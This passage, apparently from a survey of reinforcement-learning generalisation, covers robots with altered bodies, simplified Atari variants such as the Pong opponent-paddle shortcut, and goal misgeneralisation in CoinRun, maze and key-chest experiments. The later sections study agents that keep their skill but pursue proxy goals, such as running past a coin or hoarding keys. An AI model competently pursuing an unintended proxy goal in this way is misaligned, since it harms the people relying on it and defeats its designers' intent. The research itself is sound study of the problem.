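Negative returns mean that penalties, for example for wasted energy or unwanted contact with the ground, outweighed everything the robot earned.

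Some of these bodies may just be bad at running. The ant's results allow a rough check. The plain policy trained on the narrower range dropped from 2,164 to 1,034 on bodies with changes of up to 30%, a loss of 1,130 points. When Chiappa and colleagues trained a policy on that wider range and gave it the measurements, it averaged 1,723 on these bodies. Different training and inputs could therefore recover at least 689 of the lost points, or about three-fifths.

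Giving the network the body's measurements hardly helped outside the training range. During training, the inputs for limb length never differed from normal by more than 10%, so the network had not learned how to respond to a leg 50% longer, even when it received the correct length.

The measurements helped much more when training covered a wide range of bodies, because a policy that can't tell such different bodies apart has to compromise between them. After training with changes of up to 50%, the plain ant policy had a mean return of 391 on bodies from that range, against 974 for the policy with measurements. On nearly normal bodies, changed by up to 10%, the plain policy averaged 358 and the policy with measurements averaged 1,665.

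Rajeswaran and colleagues found almost no such drawback when they varied the hopper's torso mass. The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the reason, but changing nine measurements by up to 50% places far more conflicting demands on a policy than changing one mass.

The paper's network, DMAP, estimates the body's shape from the last 30 steps of movement, about half a second. After training on the wide range, it scored 960 points on the ant, about as well as the policy with measurements. But after training on changes of up to 10%, its score also fell, from 2,240 points to 129 on the most altered bodies. Inferring the body's shape, like receiving its measurements, is of little help if the policy has never trained on similar shapes.

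These declines look gradual partly because each figure is an average over 100 bodies. Even if every body had a sharp threshold like the pendulum's, the mean could fall smoothly as one body after another crossed its threshold. Chiappa and colleagues also gradually shortened one of the ant's legs until it was gone. The return fell steadily, by a similar amount whichever leg they chose. An ant with three good legs can presumably still crawl, whereas the episode ends when a hopper loses its balance.

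Resizing a simulated robot can expose faults in the simulator too. Half-cheetahs with very thin, light limbs could swing them fast enough to move forward without touching the ground, apparently ignoring gravity. The team stopped this by limiting how far the limbs could shrink.

### After some practice on the new body

A robot's owner may be able to give it a little practice after changing a part. *ODRL* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark for this situation, so its results concern adaptation rather than zero-shot transfer. The benchmark includes 80 altered versions of four robots: the ant, half-cheetah, hopper and walker. Some multiply friction or gravity by 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5. Others restrict a joint, such as the ant's hip, which normally turns 30 degrees each way but is limited to 24, 15 or 6. The rest resize body parts, including the legs of the ant and walker, the thigh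 of the half-cheetah, the foot of the hopper, and the torsos of all but the ant. At medium strength, the ant's legs can be half their original size.

In the main comparison, agents took a million steps in the original environment and 100,000 in the altered one. Lyu and colleagues tested locomotion with the ant and the walker, and changed body shape by resizing the legs. They scored each method on a scale where random actions get 0 and an expert trained for the altered robot gets 100.

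No method was best everywhere. Ordinary fine-tuning often gave poor results when the legs or the gravity had changed. Surprisingly, the standard algorithm SAC did well on many changes when it simply learned from both robots' experience together. Several more elaborate methods try to decide which experience from the original robot still applies. One of them, DARC, adjusts the reward for each step in the original environment by

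$$\log \frac{P_{\text{new}}(s' \mid s, a)}{P_{\text{old}}(s' \mid s, a)}$$

where the two probabilities are those of reaching the same next state in the new and old environments. If a movement is ten times less likely to have the same result on the new body, the agent loses about 2.3 points for it. The probabilities are unknown, so DARC estimates the ratio with networks that learn to tell the two robots' experience apart.

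Performance on the original robot did not reliably predict performance on the altered one. Lyu and colleagues measured performance before and after the change on an ant with half the usual friction and a walker with a restricted foot joint. On the ant, the VGDF method did well after the change but badly in the original environment, while DARC tended to do the opposite. The comparison covers only two tasks, but the result fits the pendulum example, in which two controllers with the same training score had very different margins.

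A more severe change was not always harder to learn. Almost every method did well on an ant with severely restricted ankles, even with only 5,000 recorded steps from the altered robot. Perhaps the ant could run without moving its ankles much.

The methods did far worse on a simulated hand. Its four fingers shrank to a half, a quarter or an eighth of their normal size, while the thumb stayed the same. The main comparison used only the mildest shrinkage and a similarly mild restriction of the finger joints, with tasks such as twirling a pen and opening a door. Most methods still failed, and only DARC and a close relative did comparatively well. Some of this difficulty has little to do with transfer, because SAC learned nothing useful even when trained directly on the altered hands for five million steps.

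### Several changes at once

Each ODRL task alters one kind of physical property. Lyu and colleagues note that moving a policy from a simulator to a real robot may involve several changes at once, and testing each change separately can miss how they interact.

In the pendulum example, a controller with a gain of 10.3 keeps the rod upright if the rod becomes 4% longer, which raises the minimum gain needed to 10.19. It also copes with a weight that is 4% heavier. If both changes happen together, the minimum rises to 10.6 and the controller fails.

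Changes of body and appearance can combine in a similar way. Suppose the controller measures the lean with a camera, and someone tilts the camera so that every reading is wrong by 1 degree. With a gain of 10.3 and the normal rod, the pendulum settles about 16 degrees from upright. If the rod is also 4% longer, the pendulum settles at about 25 degrees, although the longer rod alone would cause no lean. A gain of 15 keeps the lean at about 3 degrees with either rod.

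## Game variants that are easier for people and harder for agents

When a change lowers an agent's score, the new task may simply be harder, as it probably was for some of the resized ants. Video games allow a clearer test, because an experimenter can make the game easier by removing a danger or restricting an opponent. If the agent still does worse, added difficulty can't explain the lower score.

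In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) count a change to a game as a simplification if it doesn't lower the scores of people who have learned the original. In Freeway, for example, the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and any car that hits the chicken knocks it back. One simplified version stops all the cars. The team's project page lists crossing a road without moving cars among the simple tasks that agents fail. A policy that has learned to let each car pass before moving on might wait forever for a stopped car to pass.

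A change that makes a game easier for people can still remove something a learning algorithm needs to earn points. Witty and colleagues checked for this in Amidar by training new agents directly on the variant. The evidence is strongest when people can handle a variant and new agents can learn it, but agents trained on the original game fail.

### Earlier experiments with altered games

Early tests rarely met that standard. Besides raising the paddle, the Breakout experiments in *Schema Networks* included a variant with a wall in the middle of the field and another with no bricks, in which the player had to keep several balls in the air. The planning method's score with the raised paddle shows that good play was possible in that variant. But juggling several balls is harder than returning one, for people as well as agents.

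Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, trained DQN on the default settings of four Atari games and tested it on the games' other built-in modes and difficulty settings, where it mostly did poorly. Two standard remedies for overfitting improved the results. One was a penalty on large weights, and the other was dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. But Delfosse and colleagues point out that the game variants were more complex than the originals, so a lower score on them doesn't prove that the agent had learned the wrong thing.

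Witty and colleagues came closer to simplifying a game when they removed the enemies from Amidar, but the test was inconclusive because their newly trained agents scored low.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Pong is a much clearer case. Each side has a paddle that moves up and down, and a side scores when the other misses the ball. The programmed opponent moves its paddle down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it. The height of the opponent's paddle is therefore a good guide to the height of the ball, and an agent can use the paddle's height in place of the ball's.

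As an illustration, suppose a policy moves its own paddle toward the height

$$\text{target} = w\,b + (1 - w)\,e$$

where *b* is the height of the ball, *e* the height of the opponent's paddle and *w* the weight on the ball. As long as the opponent tracks the ball closely, *e* and *b* are almost equal, so every value of *w* gives nearly the same target and earns nearly the same return. Now suppose the opponent stops at height 40 while the ball flies to height 100. A policy with *w* = 1 still goes to 100. A policy with *w* = 0.2 goes to 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 40 = 52 and misses the ball by a wide margin.

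Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) built this test in *HackAtari*. They had no access to the games' source code, so their software changes the console's memory while a game runs. In Pong, two memory cells hold the height of the opponent's paddle, but only overwriting cell 21 moves the paddle, because the game replaces the value in cell 50 at the next step. The software compares the ball's current and previous positions to determine its direction. While the ball is heading for the agent, the software keeps the opponent at the height where it last hit the ball. The opponent moves normally again once the agent has returned the ball. The ball's flight does not change, but the opponent has farther to move to reach it.

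Pong's score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, and a game ends when one side reaches 21 points. Agents trained with the algorithm PPO averaged 16.0 in the normal game and −12.6 against the modified opponent. New PPO agents trained against the modified opponent averaged 18.1, so the algorithm can learn this version at least as well as the original.

People played poorly in both games, averaging −13.7 in the normal one and −12.2 in the modified one. The agents did about as badly in the modified game, but their scores had dropped by almost 29 points when the opponent stopped tracking the ball, while people's scores had not dropped. Without that cue, the agents lost their skill at returning the ball, unlike agents that stay competent while pursuing the wrong object.

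Importance maps, a common tool for inspecting networks, would not have exposed the problem. They highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's choice. For Pong agents, these are the ball and both paddles, as one might expect of a player who follows the whole game. But the maps do not show how the network uses each object, and a policy with *w* = 0.2 would also depend on all three.

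The test doesn't rule out that the agents failed because the screen looked unfamiliar, which can disrupt a network in many ways. These agents don't usually see a paddle stand still while the ball crosses the screen. Hiding the opponent also made agents miss the ball, but that screen is unfamiliar too. A more specific test would place the opponent's paddle at a false height and check whether the agent moves toward it. Still, the shortcut explains both failures, and the training game gave the agents no reason to avoid it.

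### Nine altered games

In 2024, Delfosse and colleagues repeated the comparison on eight other variants. They trained PPO for 10 million frames with three random seeds, and at least three people played each game. The table gives mean scores.

| Game and change | PPO, original game | Same agents, variant | PPO trained on variant | People, original game | People, variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
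| Pong, opponent waits after its shot | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Freeway, all cars at the same speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
| Freeway, all cars the same colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 |
| Frostbite, ice blocks don't move | 313 | 265 | 991 | 4,916 | 29,360 |
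| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |
| Boxing, only one arm can punch | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |

In Freeway, Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders, agents trained from scratch on the variants roughly matched or beat the original agents' scores on the original games, so PPO could learn the variants. People's scores did not drop much on the variants, though with so few players some of the differences are uncertain. For example, their scores on the two Ms. Pac-Man mazes had standard deviations of 3,725 and 5,097, both larger than the difference between the means.

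In Frostbite, the player jumps across floating ice blocks to build an igloo. Holding the blocks still barely lowered the score of agents trained on the original game, but agents trained from scratch with still blocks scored almost four times as much as those agents. The original agents mostly failed to take advantage of the easier game.

The apparent collapses are worst in Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, where fresh agents also scored zero. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs to her joey while monkeys attack her, and she also earns points for punching them. Delfosse and colleagues explain that the PPO agents never learned to reach the end of a level because they were never rewarded for doing so during training. Removing the monkeys makes the level safer for a person who understands that the aim is to reach the joey, but it takes away the frequent small rewards that PPO could learn from. The zeros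 show that the agents had not learned to rescue the joey, but they aren't evidence that an ability to climb broke down when the monkeys disappeared.

Boxing fails the other test. People scored 13 points lower with one arm, so by the team's own yardstick this was not a simplification.

### Eight kinds of agent and 15 games with people

By the time of the 2025 study, HackAtari had grown from 50 variations of 16 games to more than 224 variations of more than 33 games. Delfosse and colleagues trained agents on the original versions of 17 games for 200 million frames, repeating actions at random to keep the agents from memorising sequences of moves. They then tested the agents on one to four variations of each game.

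Three of the methods, DQN, C51 and i-DQN, estimate the values of actions. PPO and IMPALA adjust the policy directly, and IMPALA used a larger network than the others. The remaining three work with objects instead of raw images. Every kind of agent lost a significant part of its performance across the full set of variations, so the problem isn't limited to one algorithm.

The team measured each loss relative to random play:

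$$\text{change} = \frac{(S_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{new}}) - (S_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}})}{|S_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}}|}$$

*S* is the agent's score, and *R* is the score of random actions in the same version of the game. A value of −0.5 means that the agent's margin over random play fell by half.

For the human study, the team chose 15 games and one variation of each. They recruited participants aged 18 to 73 online, but no professional players, who might do well at any video game. Each participant played only one game, practising the original for 10 to 15 minutes. The team then scored them for 15 minutes on each version.

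People kept up their performance on many of the variations, while IMPALA lost more than half of its margin over random play on 10 of the 15. One of those ten is Bowling, where IMPALA's raw score rose. An agent's margin can shrink even when its score rises, if random play improves more. For example, if an agent goes from 40 points to 50 while random play goes from 20 to 42, the agent's margin shrinks from 20 to 8, a loss of 60%. Such a loss doesn't mean that the agent bowled worse, though subtracting the random score is a fair way to avoid crediting an agent for points that anyone would get.

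IMPALA nevertheless stayed above the human level on average across the variations. An agent with five times the human margin can lose 60% of its margin and still have twice the human one. But the human level comes from published expert scores on the original games, and experts might well score higher on the simplified ones.

The preprint gives the number of participants as both 128 and 134, and the number of variations in the main test of the agents as both 30 and 32. In January 2026, its public record still listed only the original version of 27 May 2025, so no revision had corrected these discrepancies. They are too small to affect the main finding. With either number of participants, about nine people played each game, so the average for a single game could depend heavily on who played it.

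### Where the comparison with people is uneven

People had 15 minutes on each variation and could learn throughout, for example by trying a different approach after losing a few points. The agents' weights were frozen, so their scores measure zero-shot transfer, while the human scores include adaptation.

Giving the agents the same 15 minutes would probably not help them much. At Atari's 60 frames per second, that is 54,000 frames, and the PPO agents of 2024 took 10 million to learn a game. But such a test would measure how quickly people and agents learn, as well as what they had already learned from the original. Comparing people's very first attempts with the agents' scores would separate the two better. (People also bring knowledge of roads, ladders and enemies from outside the game.)

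The order of play also favoured people. They always played the original first, so they had up to half an hour of practice before the variation began, and beginners improve quickly. The agents had already had the equivalent of 39 days of continuous play and probably had much less to gain from more practice. Practice may therefore partly explain why a person scored higher on a variation than on the original. A second group that played the original for another 15 minutes, instead of a variation, would have shown how much practice alone raised scores.

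The team picked variations on which most agents had already done worse, so 10 out of 15 is not an estimate of how often IMPALA would fail on a randomly chosen simplification.

People did worse in the new Ms. Pac-Man maze than in the original, although the few players in 2024 had done better. The new maze is therefore not a simplification by the study's definition. Still, PPO agents, at least, could learn the new maze, and skill from the old one carried over poorly. In 2024, agents trained from scratch in the new maze scored 2,228, close to the original agents' normal score, while the original agents scored only 456 there.

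The Pong result holds despite these objections. The opponent's new behaviour doesn't make the game harder to learn, and agents trained from scratch against it mastered the game.

### Agents that receive objects instead of pixels

If networks fail because they rely on the wrong pixels, it might help to have them work with objects instead. The 2025 study included SCoBots, agents that base their decisions on objects and the relations between them. Their performance fell by 20% overall, the smallest drop of any method tested.

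*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) tested a milder approach called OCCAM, which still gives the network images but removes everything except the objects. Object masks keep the objects' pixels, binary masks replace each object with a white block, class masks use one shade for each kind of object, and planes put each kind in a separate layer. The table shows scores in Amidar, where the altered versions change only how the characters look.

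| Input to the network | Normal game | Enemies look like pigs | Player looks like a roller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary screen images | 565 | 555 | 150 |
| Object masks | 491 | 352 | 323 |
| Binary masks | 520 | 531 | 541 |
| Class masks | 449 | 526 | 439 |
| Planes | 526 | 108 | 527 |

The agent with ordinary images lost almost three-quarters of its score when the player's appearance changed. The agent with binary masks lost nothing in either altered version, because a white block looks much the same whatever it represents. The seemingly odd result for planes may have occurred because the software treated the pigs as a new kind of object and put them in a layer that had been empty during training, so the enemies were missing from their usual layer.

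Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2026), in *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, examine such layers more generally as a way to reduce shortcuts. Removing colours and backgrounds prevents the network from relying on them, but it leaves correlations between objects intact. A list of Pong's objects, for example, still includes the opponent's paddle, whose height predicts the ball's height as well as it does on the screen. Delfosse and colleagues report that agents with symbolic policies learned the same Pong shortcut as ordinary networks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* finds that OCCAM agents also remain vulnerable when the game's logic changes.

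### When training without noise works better

Training an agent in the environment where it will be tested doesn't always produce the best results. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) added random noise to the transitions of Atari games. They found that agents trained without the noise sometimes scored higher in the noisy versions than agents trained with it. The title refers to a tennis player who might learn better strokes indoors than in the wind.

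The same thing happened in some games where Bono and colleagues changed the behaviour of Pac-Man's ghosts or of the paddle in Pong. A change in an opponent's behaviour therefore doesn't always hurt an agent that has never met it. One plausible reason is that noise obscures the consequences of an action, so the rules are easier to learn without it. Bono and colleagues also linked the effect to exploration. Agents trained without noise tended to do better than agents trained with it when both had explored similar parts of the game, and worse when their exploration had differed.

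A high score from agents trained from scratch on a variant, as in Pong, proves that good play is possible there, but a low score doesn't prove that it's impossible, because the variant may be easy to play but hard to learn from. This is probably true of Kangaroo without monkeys and could be true of Amidar without enemies.

### JAXtari and the choice of modifications

HackAtari can only alter what the console keeps in its memory, and in practice it mostly switches off parts of a game. For instance, it can stop Kangaroo's monkeys from appearing, but it can't move the ladders. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrites 45 Atari games from scratch so that researchers can edit the rules directly and run the games faster. The new games run on a graphics processor, where PPO can complete 100 million steps from screen images in under an hour.

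The team trained PPO for 10 million steps on 15 of the rewritten games and tested it on modified versions without further training. Scores fell on most modified versions, including simplifications and purely visual changes, and rarely rose. Agents also found some of the same shortcuts as in the original Atari games, for example in Kangaroo. Training without the randomly repeated actions used in the 2025 study may have made these agents more fragile.

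An average over all the modifications is hard to interpret, however. A version of Asteroids that punishes shooting changes the reward, and a frozen policy cannot adapt to that change, so its low score is not evidence that it learned a shortcut. Breakout can have a larger or smaller paddle, but only the larger one clearly makes the game easier. *JAXtari* warns that some modifications change the goal, the difficulty or the best policy, and recommends reporting each kind separately.

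The rewritten games are slight variants of the originals. The team checked the rules against the game manuals and had people play the two versions side by side, and PPO learns at a similar pace in both. But small differences in timing and random numbers remain, and according to *JAXtari* these prevent a policy trained in one version from transferring directly to the other.

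## Agents that keep their skill but pursue the wrong object

The Pong agents that relied on the opponent's paddle stopped returning the ball when that cue failed. An agent can also keep its skill in a changed environment but use it to pursue the wrong goal. Both failures produce a low total reward, so telling them apart requires looking at what the agent does.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, showed both failures in the same agent. The agent moved through a simulated landscape full of obstacles and earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which changed from episode to episode. During training, a partner bot often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the team flipped the agent's view vertically, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. When they gave it a partner that always took a wrong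 order, it followed that partner skilfully around the obstacles and lost points again and again, whereas doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. The agent could have detected the mistake, because its observations included the rewards it had just received.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent acts competently in a new environment but pursues something other than what the reward was meant to teach. Following the wrong partner is an example, whereas getting stuck is a capability failure.

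### When an agent can be said to have a goal

An agent that walks into a corner may be heading for that corner or may just be stuck. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a test that compares two explanations of an agent's path τ. On one explanation, the path comes from an agent that is trying to maximise some reward *R*. On the other, it comes from a "device", a fixed rule *d* that maps observations to moves without any goal:

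$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here η is the weight given to each reward or rule before anyone has seen the path. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and *p*<sub>agent</sub> is on average the larger of the two.

Langosco and colleagues tested the method on a grid where any accessible square could be the goal. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths leading straight to the goal's old position were goal-directed, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random unless they happened to cross a memorised route. The method can therefore separate clear cases, but the team had scripted these paths to imitate the two failures, so it remains unproven on trained networks. In large environments the sums soon become impossible to compute, and it is hard to choose sensible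 weights for the possible goals.

Shah and colleagues use criteria that are easier to apply. The agent must do well in training and badly in the new environment, it must visibly keep its skills, and its new behaviour must be nearly optimal for some non-trivial task. The agent must also be able to achieve the intended goal in the new environment, for example after brief fine-tuning, because otherwise it lacks a capability. A network can meet these criteria without representing a goal or wanting anything.

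An agent's behaviour may also fit a goal only partly. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent gained a point for each apple it collected and lost one whenever a monster caught it. Shields earned no points, but they destroyed monsters on contact. The team trained the agent on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, then tested it on episodes of 200. In the longer episodes it often destroyed every monster, yet it kept collecting shields afterwards at the expense of apples. Its behaviour lay somewhere between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters". Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps didn't have this problem.

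### A moved coin, moved cheese and too many keys

In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers found the same behaviour with ten random seeds. Their example of a capability failure in the same game came from changing the contrast of the image.

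"Go right" and "go to the wall" both describe the agent's behaviour in ordinary levels. To distinguish between them, the team made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, which favours "go right".

The network gave a different answer when the team examined its other output. Besides choosing actions, a PPO network has a "critic" that estimates the return still to come, which training uses to judge the actions. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. The actions and the estimates therefore pointed to different goals, and neither was the coin. (The coin may still have had a slight influence on the actions. The agents missed it less often than they would have missed an invisible one.)

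The maze experiment has the same structure. A mouse learned to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the team moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner.

In the third experiment, the agents could collect keys and use them to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could be used to earn a reward, but test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agents still went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally they spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in the inventory display in the corner of the screen.

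### How many varied levels it takes

Langosco and colleagues found that CoinRun agents ran past the coin far less often when it was placed randomly in 2% of the training levels, or about 2,000 out of 100,000. Raising that share to as much as 20% helped further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level, and their agent learned to collect coins wherever they were.

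Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner of the maze and gradually enlarged the region. Agents kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) used three similar games to measure what share of training levels must call for different behaviour under the intended goal and its substitute for agents to learn the intended goal. With ordinary training, the share was about 10% in the game with cheese in a corner and the game with keys and chests, and about 1% in the game where the cheese normally lay on a dish. Below these shares, agents still scored highly on the substitute goal, so they had kept their skill.

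A few levels with the cheese away from the corner may not be enough to prevent this failure. Suppose perfect play earns 1 point per level, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 points per level on average. If training stops once the average score is within 0.01 of the best possible, it can produce that mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried methods that look for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score, and train on those. The agents then needed fewer varied levels to begin with, though some still learned the wrong goal.

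### Colour or shape

In these experiments, the reward function defines what the agent should have done, because it rewards coins, cheese or opened chests wherever they are. In Langosco and colleagues' second maze experiment, it didn't define a correct choice. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting trials where it had to cross the red line to get there. In an earlier version, the agent was trained with a yellow gem and almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem.

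Neither choice is wrong by the training reward alone. An agent would have earned the same reward in every training level by following "reach the yellow object" or "reach the line", and the test has no yellow line. Choosing the gem is a mistake only if the designers wanted the agent to reach lines, and nothing in training showed whether they did.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a problem with the original test, which seemed to show that such networks generalise by colour. The software shrank each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent received it. This made the red line disappear completely in about half the levels, while the gem disappeared in only about a fifth. In levels where the line disappeared, the agent's behaviour is hardly evidence that it rejected the line.

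Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a simpler maze, 5 squares by 5, with clearly visible objects in pure colours. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, and tested each on 1,000 new levels. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, most agents strongly preferred the gem, as before. When the line was green instead, many chose the line, while others still chose the gem.

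The explanation lies in how a computer stores colour. An image consists of separate red, green and blue channels, and pure yellow is full red plus full green. On a black background, each channel contains the following:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | Line | Line | Nothing |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem | Nothing |
| Red line | Line | Nothing | Nothing |
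| Green line | Nothing | Line | Nothing |

In training, an agent can find the yellow line through either the red or the green channel. If it uses only green, it can't see a red line and goes to the gem, so it appears to choose by colour. If the line is green instead, it looks the same in the green channel as it did in training, so the agent can go to it and appear to choose by shape. An agent that uses only red can go to the red line, but goes to the gem when the line is green.

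To test this account, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 more agents on black backgrounds. When these agents had to choose between a red and a green line, they split roughly evenly. The more strongly an agent preferred green to red, the more it tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line. The first preference explained 56% of the variation in the second, which is good support for the account but leaves a lot unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so shape may have mattered more to it than colour.

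A further 100 agents learned to reach a red line on a black background. The line appears only in the red channel, where a yellow line looks identical, yet the agents split about evenly between going to a yellow line and going to a red gem, a result Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain.

A search for rare behaviour among 512 agents trained to reach a white line found only one that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another reached its goals more slowly than random play when both lines were pure red, green or blue. All 512 had the same training procedure, so testing one agent, or even ten, could easily miss such cases.

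### Goals learned one after another

An agent's earlier training can also affect what it pursues. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring. Twelve agents learned one goal, and the other 96 learned two in sequence. Brown and Young tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object the agent reached first.

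The choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B)}}$$

Scores fitted to three-quarters of the data predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Training had not required the choices to be this predictable, because the reward never depended on a choice between two rewarded objects.

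Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour. This counts against a general rule that agents choose by colour, though it doesn't directly contradict the earlier maze results, because the objects and colours were different. Features of the first goal kept some influence after the second stage of training. If the two goals shared a feature, that feature became more influential, and the second goal's new feature gained less influence than it otherwise would have.

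Brown and Young's model shows how this could happen. It gives each feature a value and adds these up to get the value of an object. Training raises the goal's value to a fixed target, and the features that the network learns fastest take most of the increase. As a simplified example, let the target be 1, let all values start at 0, and let shape take four-fifths of any increase and colour one-fifth:

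| Training so far | Cross | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Black cross only | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |

After learning the red cross, the agent values a black cross at 0.8. Training on the black cross then adds only the missing 0.2, of which 0.04 goes to the color black. As a result, the agent values a red ring above a black ring, even though its latest goal was black. If the training order is reversed, the agent prefers the black ring.

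The full model has 57 adjustable parameters for 298 agents, including some trained with a distracting object in the maze. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it still predicted the choices of agents trained in two stages better than the alternatives they tried. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences. All the agents used the same type of network and the same algorithm. Each had only one random seed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek showed how much a seed can matter.

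### Whether "goal" adds anything to "shortcut"

All of these agents could be described as having learned shortcuts. The right-hand end of a CoinRun level predicted the reward in training, much as the opponent's paddle predicted the ball's height in Pong, and calling the end of the level a goal may add only a suggestion of intention. Abdel Sadek and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent learns a substitute reward, from other shortcuts, in which it learns a substitute rule for choosing actions.

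The distinction is useful if it helps predict behaviour, as it does in CoinRun. "Go right" describes what the agent will do across thousands of unfamiliar arrangements of obstacles, and even at a wall it can run through. Brown and Young's scores also predict choices between objects that an agent never had to choose between in training. The idea of a goal is less useful in the colour test. Saying that an agent "wants yellow things" would wrongly predict that it avoids a green line. Knowing which colour channel it uses gives a better prediction.

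The other reply, which Langosco and colleagues make, is that a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incapable one can only cause accidents. The agent that followed the wrong partner is a small example, since it did worse than an agent moving at random. But skill doesn't always make the outcome worse. In CoinRun, an agent that runs expertly past the coin and one that dies at the first obstacle both score zero. Skill adds to the harm when the wrong goal leads to something worse than doing nothing. How often that happens is still unclear, because Shah and colleagues, as they acknowledge, designed many of their examples to produce this failure.

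## Why training in a few environments leaves behaviour elsewhere unsettled

In an ordinary CoinRun level, an agent earns the same reward whether it has learned to run to the coin or just to run right. Such ties are common because the training return depends only on what a policy does in the situations that arise during training, so policies that differ only in other situations have the same return. If there are 100 other situations with three possible actions in each, there are 3<sup>100</sup> (about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup>) ways to choose actions in them without affecting the training return.

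Which of these policies results depends on other parts of the training procedure, such as the network's design, its random starting weights and the experience the agent happens to collect. Their influence often helps, since networks handle many new situations correctly, but the reward doesn't guarantee that they will.

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, varied only the experience their agent learned from. The agent had to reach a goal in a grid of four rooms joined by doorways, and it could see the whole grid. They trained DQN from 40 starting situations for 500,000 steps. The share of random actions fell to its minimum within 50,000 steps in some runs and gradually over all of training in others. The training return hardly differed, but the agents that explored for longer acted optimally in more of the situations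 they could have reached during training. They also scored higher from new starting positions, even when the doorways were in new places.

*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler example. An agent starts at the end of one arm of a cross and has to reach the centre. Each of the four training environments has its own starting arm and background colour, so on the shortest routes the colour always predicts the right move. In training, a policy that chooses moves by colour therefore earns the same return as one that chooses by position. PPO learned all four environments but failed to generalise to a new background colour.

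### A visible environment that acts like a hidden one

Sometimes the policy that earns the highest return in training is not the one that would do best in new environments. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, give the example of a robot that feeds otters in different zoos. It can find the otters by looking through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or by reading a map that shows where they are. With only a few training zoos, a network can learn to read all their maps correctly, so map-reading earns the higher training return. But if the network misreads a fifth of the maps in new zoos, looking through the windows would work better there.

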